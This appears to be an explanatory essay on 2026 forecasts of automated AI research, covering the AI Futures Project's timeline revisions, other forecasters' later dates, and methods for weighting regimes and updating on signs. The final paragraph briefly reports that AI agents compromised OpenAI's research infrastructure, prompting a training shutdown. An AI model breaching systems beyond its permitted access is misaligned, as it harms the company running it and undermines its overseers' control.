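The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecast dates and methods in 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", defined as the point when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was a faster assumed doubling time for METR's horizon, four months instead of 5.5. Another was a judgement that an Automated Coder would need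 a horizon of one year at 80% reliability, instead of three years. At the new doubling time, the shorter required horizon alone brings the date forward by about six months.

By August the group saw the choice of horizon as a serious weakness, because nobody knows what value corresponds to full automation, or whether any does. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assumed that the amount by which this factor exceeds 1 would keep doubling. In an invented example, if AI made engineers 1.25 times as fast and the excess doubled every six months, they would be 2 times as fast after a year and 5 times as fast after two years. The method measures the new input more directly, but it is still an extrapolation and assumes that no bottleneck slows the doubling.

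The largest revision came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted these figures into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. The same conversion gives about 1.2 to 2.4 times for METR's full range, and the calculation from OpenAI's survey falls at the bottom of that range. The forecast therefore depends a good deal on a number that outsiders can barely check.

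Other forecasters expect a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil also gave later dates than the AI Futures Project. The milestones differ:

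| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | A company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Erdil, November | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
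| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, on the same condition |

Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from differences in the questions. Replacing the researchers at one company requires much less than matching good professionals in every office job. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, before most of the mathematics results and METR's estimate. But differences in wording cannot explain all of the disagreement. The probability Erdil gives to AI that outperforms every expert is roughly a third to a half of the AI Futures Project's, even though he allows a year longer.

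Forecasters could accept the same measurements and still disagree this much because the growth equation is sensitive to β and to the importance of experiments. Depending on those two values, the same current rate of progress led to ten doublings in 2.2 years or in 48. Forecasters who expect AI labour to replace most experiments will arrive at early dates, while those who expect experiments to remain essential will look mainly at how fast companies can add chips. Forecasts for every occupation also depend on inputs that research at an AI company may not need, such as practice at tasks that are slow or hard to check.

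### Forecasting when the inputs may change

Forecasters can project each input separately. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms, and round the result down to tenfold growth in effective compute. Keeping the factors separate shows a forecaster what to change when one input changes, which extending only the total would not. If spending stopped growing, for example, effective compute after five years would be about 98 times lower than if all three factors had kept growing at these rates. Forecasts now also need separate projections for experiment compute and for research labour, with the labour divided into people and AI.

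A forecaster can also give weights to several regimes, such as self-sustaining acceleration, steady growth, and a slowdown caused by a shortage of experiments, instead of choosing one curve. For an input that nobody has thought of yet, the Lindy rule can at least suggest a starting weight. Reporting the regimes separately is better than averaging them. In the earlier table, the three cases in which AI does the research average 19 years, a figure that none of them supports.

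The weights should change with the evidence, which is easier if the forecaster has named the signs of a break beforehand. Suppose that someone gives acceleration a 30% chance and expects to see a certain sign with 80% probability if it is happening and 20% otherwise. Seeing the sign should raise the 30% to 63%, and its absence should lower it to 10%. Without these numbers written down, it is tempting to explain away either result. For automated AI research, useful signs include:

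- The compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls faster, although companies add people and experiment compute no faster than before. This would suggest that AI labour is speeding up research.
- Agents improve at the kinds of work where they are weakest. This would mean that the human share of research is shrinking where it limits progress most.
- Researchers would give up more colleagues but less compute to keep their agents. In the growth equation this lowers a, which means that experiments are becoming the bottleneck.

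Efficiency deserves the closest attention because, in Tadepalli's simulations, knowing its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration sustains itself, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove only 24%. Companies already collect some of the data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers agent use, how researchers divide their time, code changes, experiments and a version of the ECI. OpenAI has proposed that other AI companies publish similar indicators.

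Companies and governments can also break a trend by deciding to slow down, which is why the AI Futures Project makes its 2027 forecast conditional on no such slowdown. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release stopped for two weeks. A pause that short hardly affects a forecast for 2030, but a longer one could delay progress even if every estimate of compute, labour and efficiency were correct. Forecasts should therefore give a longer pause its own probability.
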